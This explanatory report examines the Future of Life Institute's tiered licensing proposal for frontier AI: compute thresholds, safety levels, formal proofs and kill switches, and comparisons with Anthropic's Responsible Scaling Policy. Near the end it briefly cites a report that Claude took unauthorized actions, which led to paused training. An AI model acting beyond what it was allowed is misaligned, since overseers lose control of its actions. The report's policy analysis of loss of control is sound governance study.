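# The Future of Life Institute's Safety Standards Policy: tiered licensing for frontier AI

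## What is the Safety Standards Policy, and why did FLI propose it?

The Safety Standards Policy (SSP) is a proposal to require government approval for the development of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has worked on the risks of powerful technologies since 2014, published it on 30 October 2023 and last updated it on 6 November. The policy sorts AI systems into four levels, by the amount of computation used to train them or by what they can do. At the lowest level, a developer has no obligations to the authorities. At the highest, an international agency must approve a safety plan before training starts and certify a mathematical proof of safety before the system goes into use. The policy takes up one table and a page of notes in FLI's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023), after a scorecard that rates other proposals. It has no legal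 force, and FLI concedes in the document that the framework needs more specification.

### Compute, AGI and licensing

To train a model, a developer repeatedly runs data through it and adjusts its internal numbers to improve its output. Each addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers in this process is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and the total number over a whole training run is the model's training compute. FLOPS, with a capital S, instead measures speed in operations per second, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains. A cluster running at 10²⁰ FLOPS would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the lower of the SSP's two compute figures, in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

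Compute appeals to regulators because they can measure it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The Future of Life Institute's brief *Policymaking in the Pause* (April 2023) argued that compute largely correlates with a general-purpose system's capabilities and the size of its risks. Compute is also easier to monitor than talent, data or algorithms, because the largest models need thousands of specialised chips for months and the chip supply chain is highly centralised. But it is still a proxy, and any fixed threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms achieve the same capabilities with less compute.

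The policy's other central term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the policy defines as AI able to do all economically valuable cognitive tasks at the level of a human expert. A system that outperformed experts in every profession but one would not qualify. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at practically any mental task.

Governments have several tools that are weaker than licensing but often confused with it. The weakest is the voluntary commitment. Many developers have published what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls frontier AI safety frameworks, in which a company typically promises to take certain precautions if its models reach some dangerous ability. The company writes the promise itself and can rewrite it. In September 2026, Donald Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight,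 according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as telling firms to press ahead and "police yourselves".

Reporting duties have a basis in law. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on the day the SSP came out, required developers above a compute threshold to report to the government. A later order revoked it in January 2025, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Proposed laws of this type would mostly require companies to announce large training runs, describe their security, report large data centres and share test results, according to a count in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Some enacted laws go a little further. Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training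 Undermine Compute Governance?* that the EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations and adversarial testing of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and that California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers above 10²⁶, with penalties of up to $1 million. But developers that have filed the reports and run the tests do not need to wait for official approval.

Under a liability system, a company needs no permission to build a product but must pay for any harm it causes. In its April brief, FLI wanted this liability to be strict, meaning that a victim would not have to prove carelessness. But the threat of a lawsuit deters a company less when the possible damage exceeds everything it owns, and FLI is concerned about damage on that scale.

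A licensing regime bars a developer from training a system, or from releasing it, until a public authority approves. Lawyers also call this approval regulation. In 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, who heads the research institute RAND, both backed licences before the US Senate, as quoted in *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for such a regime. In November 2026, a federal permit to train advanced AI was still only a bill, which Wilkins (2026) described in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. The SSP combines licensing with registration, audits and liability, but not voluntary promises.

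### Why FLI wanted binding rules

FLI's case starts from what the companies had admitted. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, expected AGI within two to three years and put the chance of an ultimately catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent. None of the three companies slowed down, and FLI writes in the SSP that they were "unwilling or unable" to do so.

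In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) leaned toward the view that AI labs would like to pause but feel competitive pressure to continue. A company that paused alone would lose customers and investors to its rivals, which would build the dangerous system anyway. A rule that binds every company removes that disadvantage. If companies are simply unwilling to pause, the rule is even more necessary, so FLI's conclusion that one is needed holds either way.

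A national licence ends the race only among companies in that country. When critics asked in March 2023 whether other countries would catch up, FLI replied that a six-month pause was too short for that. That answer doesn't apply to the SSP, which has no end date, so the policy needs the international agency that FLI puts at the top of it.

FLI also argues from precedent. Makers of drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors must all meet safety standards that a federal agency enforces, and people still enjoy the products. FLI asks why AI should be different. Its president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, argued that timely regulation would also have protected the nuclear industry's business. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, Tegmark (2023) wrote that insufficient oversight led to the partial meltdown of the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, and that the United States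 then authorised no new nuclear plant for over thirty years.

The example only partly supports Tegmark's argument. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was already licensing reactors when the accident happened in 1979, and Tegmark blames part of the long lull in building new plants on reactionary measures that made them costly and infeasible. The case supports competent licensing, which requires knowing what to check. Tegmark admits in the same statement that researchers cannot yet reliably understand and predict the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems.

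FLI thinks the public would lose very little under such rules, because it draws a distinction, which it calls crude, between "commercial AI" and "AGI pursuit". Commercial AI covers every use that already has commercial value, such as medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, industrial robots, art generation, and language models that make office workers faster. AGI pursuit is the attempt to build AGI and eventually a superintelligence that could leave humans with no economic role. FLI argues that the benefits that excite most people come from commercial AI and do not require AGI pursuit. Tegmark went further and told the senators that experts believed the current generation of systems, with more tuning and imagination, could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had yet conceived.

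Most of the disagreement is about this premise. If some of the wanted cures and discoveries do need stronger systems than those of 2023, the policy has a downside that FLI has not accounted for. The distinction is also hard to apply in practice, because it sorts AI by purpose, while the SSP's levels depend on compute and capability, and one training run can serve both purposes. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, dates the first known model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025. That model was Grok-3, a commercial chatbot model from xAI, and its compute puts it in the SSP's second-highest level. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above that threshold by the start of 2027. The rules therefore extend well into commercial AI, even if FLI reserves the strictest ones for AGI.

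Shorter forecasts for AGI also gave FLI a reason to act quickly. The SSP includes a plot from the forecasting site Metaculus, in which the expected wait for the first "weakly general" AI system fell from twenty years to three within eighteen months. Such a system is a much easier target than AGI as FLI defines it, so the plot makes the policy's top level look closer than the forecasters had predicted.

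### From a pause to a standard

Most elements of the SSP date from the spring of 2023. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March with more than 31,000 signatures, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, while policymakers set up regulators, tracked large pools of compute, and arranged for certification and liability. In its April brief, FLI turned this list into recommendations, including mandatory certification before release and a risk assessment before developers could access large amounts of compute.

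The labs did not pause. In September FLI told the British government, in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023), that the race "has only accelerated" and that no company had developed the shared protocols. FLI also asked for licences for large training runs in that document, and for deployment in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). In October the SSP added a series of levels, each with its own requirement. It would also have developers wait until a system meets the standard, however long that takes, instead of pausing for the letter's minimum of six months.

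In the SSP, FLI advocates "an immediate pause on all AI systems" that fall short of the standards, and two pages later it writes "let's not pause AI". These statements seem to contradict each other, but in the second, "AI" means the whole field, including existing products and ordinary research. FLI wants to pause the training of ever-larger models until they meet reasonable safety standards. It had made the same distinction in March, when it said it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general and exempted systems already on the market.

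Read literally, the first sentence covers every system that lacks a registration or audit required at its level. Few countries had an authority that could register or audit such systems in October 2023, so the sentence would have covered most of the large chatbots then on sale. FLI almost certainly didn't mean this, because it promised that commercial AI would continue. The narrower reading makes more sense, but a legislator would have to write it into the law.

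### The SSP and FLI's demands on Washington

FLI released the SSP on 30 October 2023, just before governments met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November for the first AI Safety Summit. FLI's *AI Safety Summits* page lists the SSP among the institute's contributions to that meeting. On 24 October, Tegmark had given his statement to the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings convened by the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer. A day later, FLI and Encode Justice, a youth movement with nearly 900 members, published *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), an open letter to four senators and four representatives.

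The SSP is neither a US bill nor a draft of one. FLI calls for a US federal licence in the statement and the letter, and the demands differ across the three texts.

| | Senate statement, 24 October | Open letter, 25 October | SSP, 30 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | One central federal authority | A federal body like the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | National authorities, and an international agency for the top level |
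| Before release | Licence for highly capable general-purpose AI and for high-risk narrow AI | Tiered licence for general-purpose AI and high-risk narrow AI | Audit, approval or certification, depending on the level |
| Before training | No licence to develop uncontrollable AI | No specific demand | Registration, or an approved safety plan at the two upper levels |
| Registration of compute | Large purchases or leases of hardware, and large training runs | No demand | Compute specifications, as part of the training plan |
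| Liability | Developers of advanced general-purpose AI, without Section 230 protection | No demand | Developers of systems above the lowest level |

In all three, the developer bears the burden of proof. As Tegmark describes it, auditors would review safety and security protocols before training, and before release they would judge whether the expected benefits outweigh the risks. The licence could restrict publication of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because nobody can recall them once they are out. Monitoring would continue for as long as the system exists, as it does for medicines. Tegmark also wants Congress to rule out Section 230 protection for AI-generated content. Section 230 is the American statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post.

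Tegmark's ban on "uncontrollable AI" is harder to apply than it sounds. He defines the class as systems that far exceed human capacity at virtually all cognitive tasks and "therefore by definition" escape human understanding and control. This definition doesn't show that greater ability always brings loss of control, which is a question of fact. The class also differs from the SSP's top level. Under the SSP, an AI that equals human experts at every task is AGI, but Tegmark's middle category, *controllable* general-purpose AI, includes systems as capable as the brightest human minds. The same machine might therefore qualify for a licence under the statement but need a mathematical proof of safety under the SSP.

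The letter proposes a simpler regulatory system than the SSP but covers a wider range of harms. It endorses tiered licensing similar to the framework of Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, and calls for evaluators to test for bias, discrimination and manipulation as well as risks from weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is an odd choice of model agency because it does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify their own compliance, and the agency investigates and orders recalls. The drug regulator, which FLI names as its model in the SSP, is much closer to a licensing body.

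Both American texts would have the regulator weigh benefits against risks. The SSP has no such step. At its upper levels, a developer must show that the risk is low enough, or that the system is provably safe, however useful it might be. At the second-highest level, the country with jurisdiction over the lab must approve the training plan, but every country where people can use the model must approve its release, so an American licence alone would allow release only in the United States.

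## What would developers have to do at each level, and could they do it?

The Future of Life Institute calls the SSP's four levels AI Safety Levels (ASL). It took the scheme from Anthropic and tied it to legal requirements. Every level has a capability trigger, and the two upper levels also have a compute trigger. Either trigger is enough to place a model in an upper level, so a model can qualify through training compute even if its abilities are modest, or through its abilities even if it is small.

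| Level | Compute trigger | Capability trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | None | No meaningful catastrophic risk, as with a chess program or a language model from 2018 | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | None | Early signs of dangerous abilities, such as bioweapon instructions that are unreliable or no better than a search engine's | Registration with the national authority over the lab | Safety audits by national authorities wherever people can use the model |
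| ASL-3 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Substantially more risk of catastrophic misuse than from search engines or textbooks, or low-level autonomy, or the status of a "very capable foundation model" under the EU's AI Act | Approval of a safety plan by the national authority over the lab | Approval, by national authorities wherever people can use the model, of an assessment that puts the risk of major harm below an authorised level |
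| ASL-4 | 10²⁷ FLOP | Potential to enable AGI, alone or combined with other techniques | Approval of a safety plan by the IAIA | Certification by the IAIA of a formal proof that the model meets its specifications |

"IAIA" is FLI's placeholder name for an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Until governments create the agency, ASL-4 systems would need UN Security Council approval.

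To register a system at ASL-2, a developer gives the authority a training plan with details of the data, model and compute, and later reports any incidents. Before release, auditors check whether outsiders could break in and steal the model. They also red-team it, which means acting as attackers and trying to make it behave dangerously. In black-box tests they see only the model's answers, while in white-box tests they can also examine its internals.

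At ASL-3, developers must estimate risk as a probability that allows for deliberate attacks. ASL-4 replaces this estimate with formal verification, a computer-checkable mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. The specification must cover cybersecurity, controllability, alignment with human values and robustness to malicious use. It must also require a kill switch that nobody can remove and that lets the authorities shut down the system and every copy of it.

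Starting at ASL-2, a developer would be liable for harm its model causes, even indirectly. This includes harm from modified versions and from weights that the developer published, leaked or lost to hackers.

### Placing a model in a level

The training compute of most language models is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data). Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for example, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's estimate and is below the ASL-3 trigger.

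A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would pass it:

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

With twice the parameters and five times the data, the model reaches ASL-4:

6 × (2 × 10¹²) × 10¹⁴ = 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The second model is in ASL-4 regardless of what it can do. Its developer would have to prove that it is aligned with human values even if it could only forecast the weather.

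Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of biology takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the ASL-3 trigger. The model still belongs in ASL-3 if it gives people substantially more help in making a pathogen than a textbook would. But ASL-3 requires approval before training, and the developer would discover this ability only afterwards. FLI has no rule for a model that turns out to belong in a higher level than expected.

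*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a summary of an expert meeting at Oxford, offers a partial remedy. Developers would forecast a system's abilities from its compute, data and architecture, assign it to a provisional tier, and then test it during training, after training and after release. Caputo and colleagues warn that such forecasts are harder for models specialised in fields like biology, which is the case here.

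The reference to the EU's AI Act is also unclear, because the Act was still under negotiation when FLI wrote the SSP and the final version has no class called "very capable foundation models". The nearest equivalent, general-purpose models with systemic risk, starts at 10²⁵ FLOP. If a legislator equated the two, ASL-3 would start at a tenth of the compute in FLI's table and would include Llama 3.1.

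### What FLI left open

FLI does not give a number for the authorised risk at ASL-3, define major harm, or say whether the risk limit applies per year or over a system's lifetime. It also does not set a pass mark for the ASL-2 audit or penalties for developers that train without approval.

FLI also doesn't define deployment. If this means public release, a company could train an ASL-4 system under an approved plan and then use it internally without proving anything about it. The IAIA could prevent this by writing limits on internal use into the plan, but the SSP doesn't require it to.

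Developers would need approval wherever people can use a model, which affects open release most. A company that offers its model as an online service can block countries that have not yet approved it. Once a company publishes the weights, people can use them anywhere, so even an ASL-2 model would first need an audit in every country with a regulator. FLI wants national regulators to harmonise their rules through an international body, which could reduce duplicate audits, but only after the main countries have set up regulators.

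The interim rule for ASL-4 may be the least workable part. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council has a veto, so China and the United States could block each other's systems. A supporter of the SSP might accept that, because the burden of proof is on the developer and a deadlock means no one deploys AGI. But a deadlock prevents deployment only if governments comply, and a government that expects a rival's veto has a strong reason not to. The Council is also made up of diplomats, and FLI doesn't explain who would check a safety plan or a formal proof for it.

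### Is training compute a good trigger?

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the debate over compute thresholds. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend using training compute as an "initial filter" to pick out models for closer inspection. Sara Hooker objects that the link between compute and ability is an observed regularity, not a scientific law, which limits compute's value as a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler note that the alternatives also have problems, since model architecture is hard to quantify and data quality has no standard measure.

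Recent models support Hooker's objection. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

The strongest evidence came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some with considerably less. These included models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Based on compute alone, most of Anthropic's new models that year would not have needed the SSP's approval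 before training.

Two techniques make training compute a less reliable measure of a model's ability. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires much of the large one's skill with a fraction of the compute. A developer can also let a trained model use more computation on each answer. Scholefield and colleagues report disagreement over whether a threshold should count this later computation, and FLI doesn't address the question.

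FLI replies that the IAIA may lower the compute triggers as algorithms improve, and that the capability triggers apply to any model that falls below the compute triggers. The second reply is better, since a frontier model below 10²⁶ FLOP could still enter ASL-3 through its abilities. But the regulator would then have to test abilities, which, unlike counting operations, it mostly can't do in advance. The first reply depends on the IAIA, which doesn't exist, and Heim and Koessler think thresholds may need revision every couple of months.

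Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026, according to McCandlish. That would greatly increase the number of regulated models. Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, contains 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Only two of them, Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶), exceed 10²⁶, and none exceeds 10²⁷. Grok 4 came later and would be a third model above the ASL-3 trigger.

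It is uncertain whether any model has reached the ASL-4 trigger. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from Anthropic's total supply of compute that its Claude Mythos used around 10²⁷ FLOP. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters whether anyone will train a model of that size before June 2027. It will settle the question using developers' statements or, if there are none, outside estimates. Such estimates are rough. Epoch AI's estimates of compute from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator under the SSP would have better figures, because developers would have to state their compute in the training plan.

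The number of models covered will also grow if the triggers stay where they are. Epoch AI's median projection is 235 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, with 61 in a conservative scenario and 528 in an aggressive one. Epoch concludes that regulators must either cope with large numbers of models or raise their thresholds over time. FLI expects to lower the thresholds instead, so a regulator that follows FLI will need far more staff each year.

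Compute may still matter, though. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure refers only to "most" models, so the strongest ones could have used more compute. Nesov estimated that a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest, would need about 10²⁶ FLOP even with the newest algorithms. This is an outsider's guess, but if it's roughly right, the ASL-3 trigger still covers the most capable systems, with almost no margin left.

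Regulators could measure something closer to ability instead. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that labs base common limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss falls when algorithms improve, even if compute stays the same. However, Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning. That stage teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, so a model could become more dangerous without its loss changing.

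### Can anyone put a number on catastrophic risk?

FLI models the ASL-3 bound on aircraft, nuclear and medicine safety, where engineers calculate the probabilities of various harms. Caputo and colleagues agree that such calculations are the best practice where they work. They think the approach could work for cyberattacks, because the field has long experience and incident reports provide a baseline. They also expect that minor attacks with AI will probably come before major ones and supply data.

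Loss of control over an AI system is much harder to quantify. The possible outcomes vary so widely that Caputo and colleagues doubt anyone can estimate their severity with current tools. Similarly, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) write in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes in general rest on debatable assumptions and may yield a very broad range instead of a clear threshold.

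Suppose an authority permits a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, and a developer's best estimate is 1 in 100,000, with a plausible range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. The best estimate is well within the limit, but a *bound* has to cover the top of the range, which is ten times the limit.

The tests behind such an estimate are also immature. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to a prompt can significantly alter a model's score, and they quote the UK's AI Security Institute warning that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. They also report that the researcher Luca Righetti suggested running randomised trials of whether non-experts with AI help could create a bioweapon. Such a trial would measure danger more directly than a biology quiz, although it would cover only one threat at a time.

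Both research groups recommend margins of safety because of the uncertainty. Caputo and colleagues want larger margins where measurement is poor and where the possible harm is greater. For risks that nobody can quantify, they would use detailed scenarios, placing a system in a lower tier if a harm partly appears and in the highest tier if it fully appears. This is a sensible fallback, but a legislator would have to add it because FLI asks for "quantitative safety bounds".

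Without the fallback, ASL-3 could amount to a ban. A developer that can't measure a risk can't show that it is below the limit, even if the system is harmless. FLI would probably accept this, since it wants developers to wait until they can meet the standard. Caputo and colleagues similarly argue that extremely capable systems may be unacceptable whatever precautions the developer takes, as long as attackers can remove or bypass a model's safeguards, which they currently can.

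Limiting each system's risk also doesn't limit the total risk. If 200 systems each carried an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 2 percent a year. Caputo and colleagues stress that society bears the combined risk from all companies. To limit the total, an authority would have to tighten the limit for each system as the number of systems grew, or divide a fixed amount of risk among the developers.

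### Can a developer prove a neural network safe?

The idea behind ASL-4 comes from work that Tegmark published with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro shortly before the SSP. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argue that humans can trust a powerful AI without understanding it if the AI supplies a proof of its safety. Finding a proof may take enormous ability, but a short, simple program can check it. Because they don't expect anyone to verify a giant neural network directly, they propose that AI tools extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to reason about. Secure hardware would then refuse to run any code that lacked a valid proof. Such hardware might also make the non-removable kill-switch feasible, because a thief who has a model's weights can delete a switch that exists only in software.

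In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, say such a proof requires three things: a mathematical model of the world the AI acts on, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification within that model. They also allow weaker guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. FLI's wording at ASL-4, that a model "provably meets required specifications", seems stricter.

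Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns symbols and not the physical world. A proof is only as reliable as its model of the world, and for the threats people worry about most, such as engineered pathogens, nobody has a nearly precise enough model of the human body. Supporters can answer that engineers already rely on imperfect models to certify bridges and aircraft, and that a cautious model can include a margin for error. That answer is fair for a kill-switch or a cryptographic lock, which designers build to behave predictably, but it is much weaker for a system that talks to millions of people.

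In 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of famous open problems in mathematics, so the hope that AI could find long and difficult proofs looks far more realistic than it did when FLI wrote the policy. But those problems already had exact statements. Someone would first have to write an exact statement of "alignment with human values", and a proof checker can't verify that the statement captures what people meant. And if some prompt does make a model help with an attack, even a better prover couldn't prove that the model is robust to malicious use, so its developer would have to build a different system.

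## How does the policy compare with other proposals, and how did FLI revise it?

The document that sets out the SSP also contains a scorecard of 17 AI governance proposals, including the SSP itself, as they stood before the Bletchley summit. The Future of Life Institute rates each proposal on 12 yes-or-no criteria, using research by Peter Park of MIT. Seven criteria concern requirements: any safety measures (even voluntary ones), registration, outside audits, a burden of proof on the developer, numerical risk limits, liability, and limits on compute. Three more concern whether a proposal avoids exempting open-source models, language models and military AI. The last two are whether it calls for an international regulator and whether it does not advocate replacing humanity with AI.

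FLI doesn't add up the ticks, but the totals range from zero to twelve.

| Ticks | Proposals |
|---|---|
| 12 | Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Shut it All Down" |
| 11 | FLI's SSP; PauseAI's proposal; Treaty on AI Safety and Collaboration |
| 10 | Ditchley Declaration |
| 9 | GovAI's International AI Organization; "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" |
| 8 | EU AI Act compromise proposal; AI Treaty open letter |
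| 7 | Chinese AI policy |
| 6 | President Biden's executive order; French proposal to revise the EU AI Act |
| 5 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy; UK government's "Emerging Processes" |
| 4 | Partnership on AI's deployment guidance |
| 1 | Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" |
| 0 | Richard Sutton's "AI Succession" |

FLI writes that its framework largely reflects a consensus among AI policy experts, but the 17 proposals compared only partly support this. Eleven require registration and nine require outside audits, but seven put the burden of proof on the developer and only four, including the SSP, set numerical risk limits. So the SSP's ASL-2 requirements resemble what many others proposed in 2023, while its requirements at the upper levels are much more unusual.

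FLI chose the criteria and graded its own policy, and one of its marks is generous. It gives a tick for quantitative risk bounds to proposals that define numerical limits on risk or harm. The SSP got this tick even though it leaves every such number to the authorities. FLI was stricter about compute limits, giving the SSP a cross because its compute figures only trigger duties and don't cap compute.

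The totals are also misleading because every tick counts the same. The French proposal requires audits and proof of safety but exempts language models, so it would miss most frontier AI, yet it ties with Biden's order. Yudkowsky, a researcher who wants to halt large training runs worldwide, gets full marks for a magazine article, presumably because a ban makes the weaker requirements unnecessary. Biden's order gets only half marks, even though federal agencies had to carry it out. Four of Anthropic's five ticks are for not making certain exemptions and not wanting AI to replace humanity.

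The comparison leaves out an obvious candidate, the licensing framework of Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. Five days earlier, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute had declared their "firm support" for a similar regime. The framework would have earned eight or nine ticks on FLI's criteria, about as many as the EU AI Act. The exact count depends on whether a developer proves its models safe by running safety programmes.

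### Anthropic's policy and the pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the source of FLI's four levels, in September 2023. The RSP commits the company to stronger safeguards against misuse and theft if a model passes a certain capability threshold. An AI Safety Level in the RSP is a set of safeguards, whereas in the SSP it is a class of systems that need a certain kind of approval. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it couldn't yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. FLI's strictest requirement, the formal proof, falls within this largely undefined range.

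The more important difference is who decides. Anthropic judges its own models and safeguards, and under the SSP a public authority would do so.

Critics attacked RSPs just before the Bletchley summit, which had "responsible capabilities scaling" on its agenda. Tegmark compared the phrase "responsible scaling" to "clean coal". Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, made five objections:

- RSPs reverse the burden of proof that is usual in dangerous industries. A company may keep scaling until a test shows that its model is dangerous, when it should have to show that the model is safe.
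- Nobody outside the company enforces the promises, and the company can set them aside if it thinks a competitor is more reckless.
- Nobody has the safeguards that AGI-like systems would need.
- A company doesn't have to specify what it will do after it finds a dangerous ability.
- The tests cover only the dangers that someone has thought of, and users regularly discover new abilities long after release.

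The objections about missing safeguards and inadequate tests also apply to the SSP. A regulator would need the same tests to apply FLI's capability triggers, and Miotti concedes that AI experts do not know how to show that a system is safe. The SSP differs in that a developer without evidence of safety has to wait.

Two of the other objections were too strong in Anthropic's case. The original RSP, as quoted by PC Gamer, said that if safeguards fell behind, the level system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The exception for reckless competitors at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor on track to cause an imminent global catastrophe, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. But Anthropic's second version widened it to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, so Miotti's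 criticism became more accurate.

Anthropic argued for the RSP on the grounds that a company could start before governments did. It hoped that its own teams would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, that competitors would copy the policy, and that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act. Some of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. To meet its own ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it switched on the full safeguards in May 2025. California, New York and the EU have started to require developers to publish frameworks of this kind. Those laws are weaker than licensing, but governments probably wouldn't have written them in this form without the voluntary versions.

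On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the pledge to pause in version 3.0 of the RSP and turned several of its stricter commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. FLI cited the same competitive pressure in 2023 as the reason for binding rules. Williams and Freund point out that by this logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. But many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

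Another of Anthropic's reasons was that its capability thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials would be better evidence, but they take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. This ambiguity is also a problem for FLI, because a regulator would face it in FLI's capability triggers while knowing less about the model than its developer does.

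Version 3.0 also ended the practice of specifying safeguards for ever higher levels. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the levels are covered only in an appendix of notes. FLI's policy thus builds on a system of levels that Anthropic invented and has largely abandoned.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for FLI's AI Safety Index found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. FLI has a stake in that conclusion and several of the reviewers share its concerns, but Anthropic's own account is consistent with their finding.

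Companies have still slowed down at times, deciding for themselves when and how. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training runs and delayed some releases, though neither was stopping altogether. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

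Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. But *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he now wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also wants mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license. His proposal is structurally much closer to the SSP than to the policy his company published in 2023.

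### Other plans for licensing

Licensing proposals differ in who grants approval, when a developer needs it, which systems it covers and what counts as evidence. Four plans from 2023 and 2024 differ from FLI's.

| Plan | Who approves | When | Which systems | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | An independent US oversight body | Before working on covered models | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting |
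| *Frontier AI Regulation* | A government regulator | Before wide release, and possibly before development | Frontier models, with 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a threshold | Compliance with safety standards |
| *Taking control* | A regulator certified by an international consortium | Before development | Systems above an unspecified "danger threshold", with a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Evidence that extinction risk is acceptably low |
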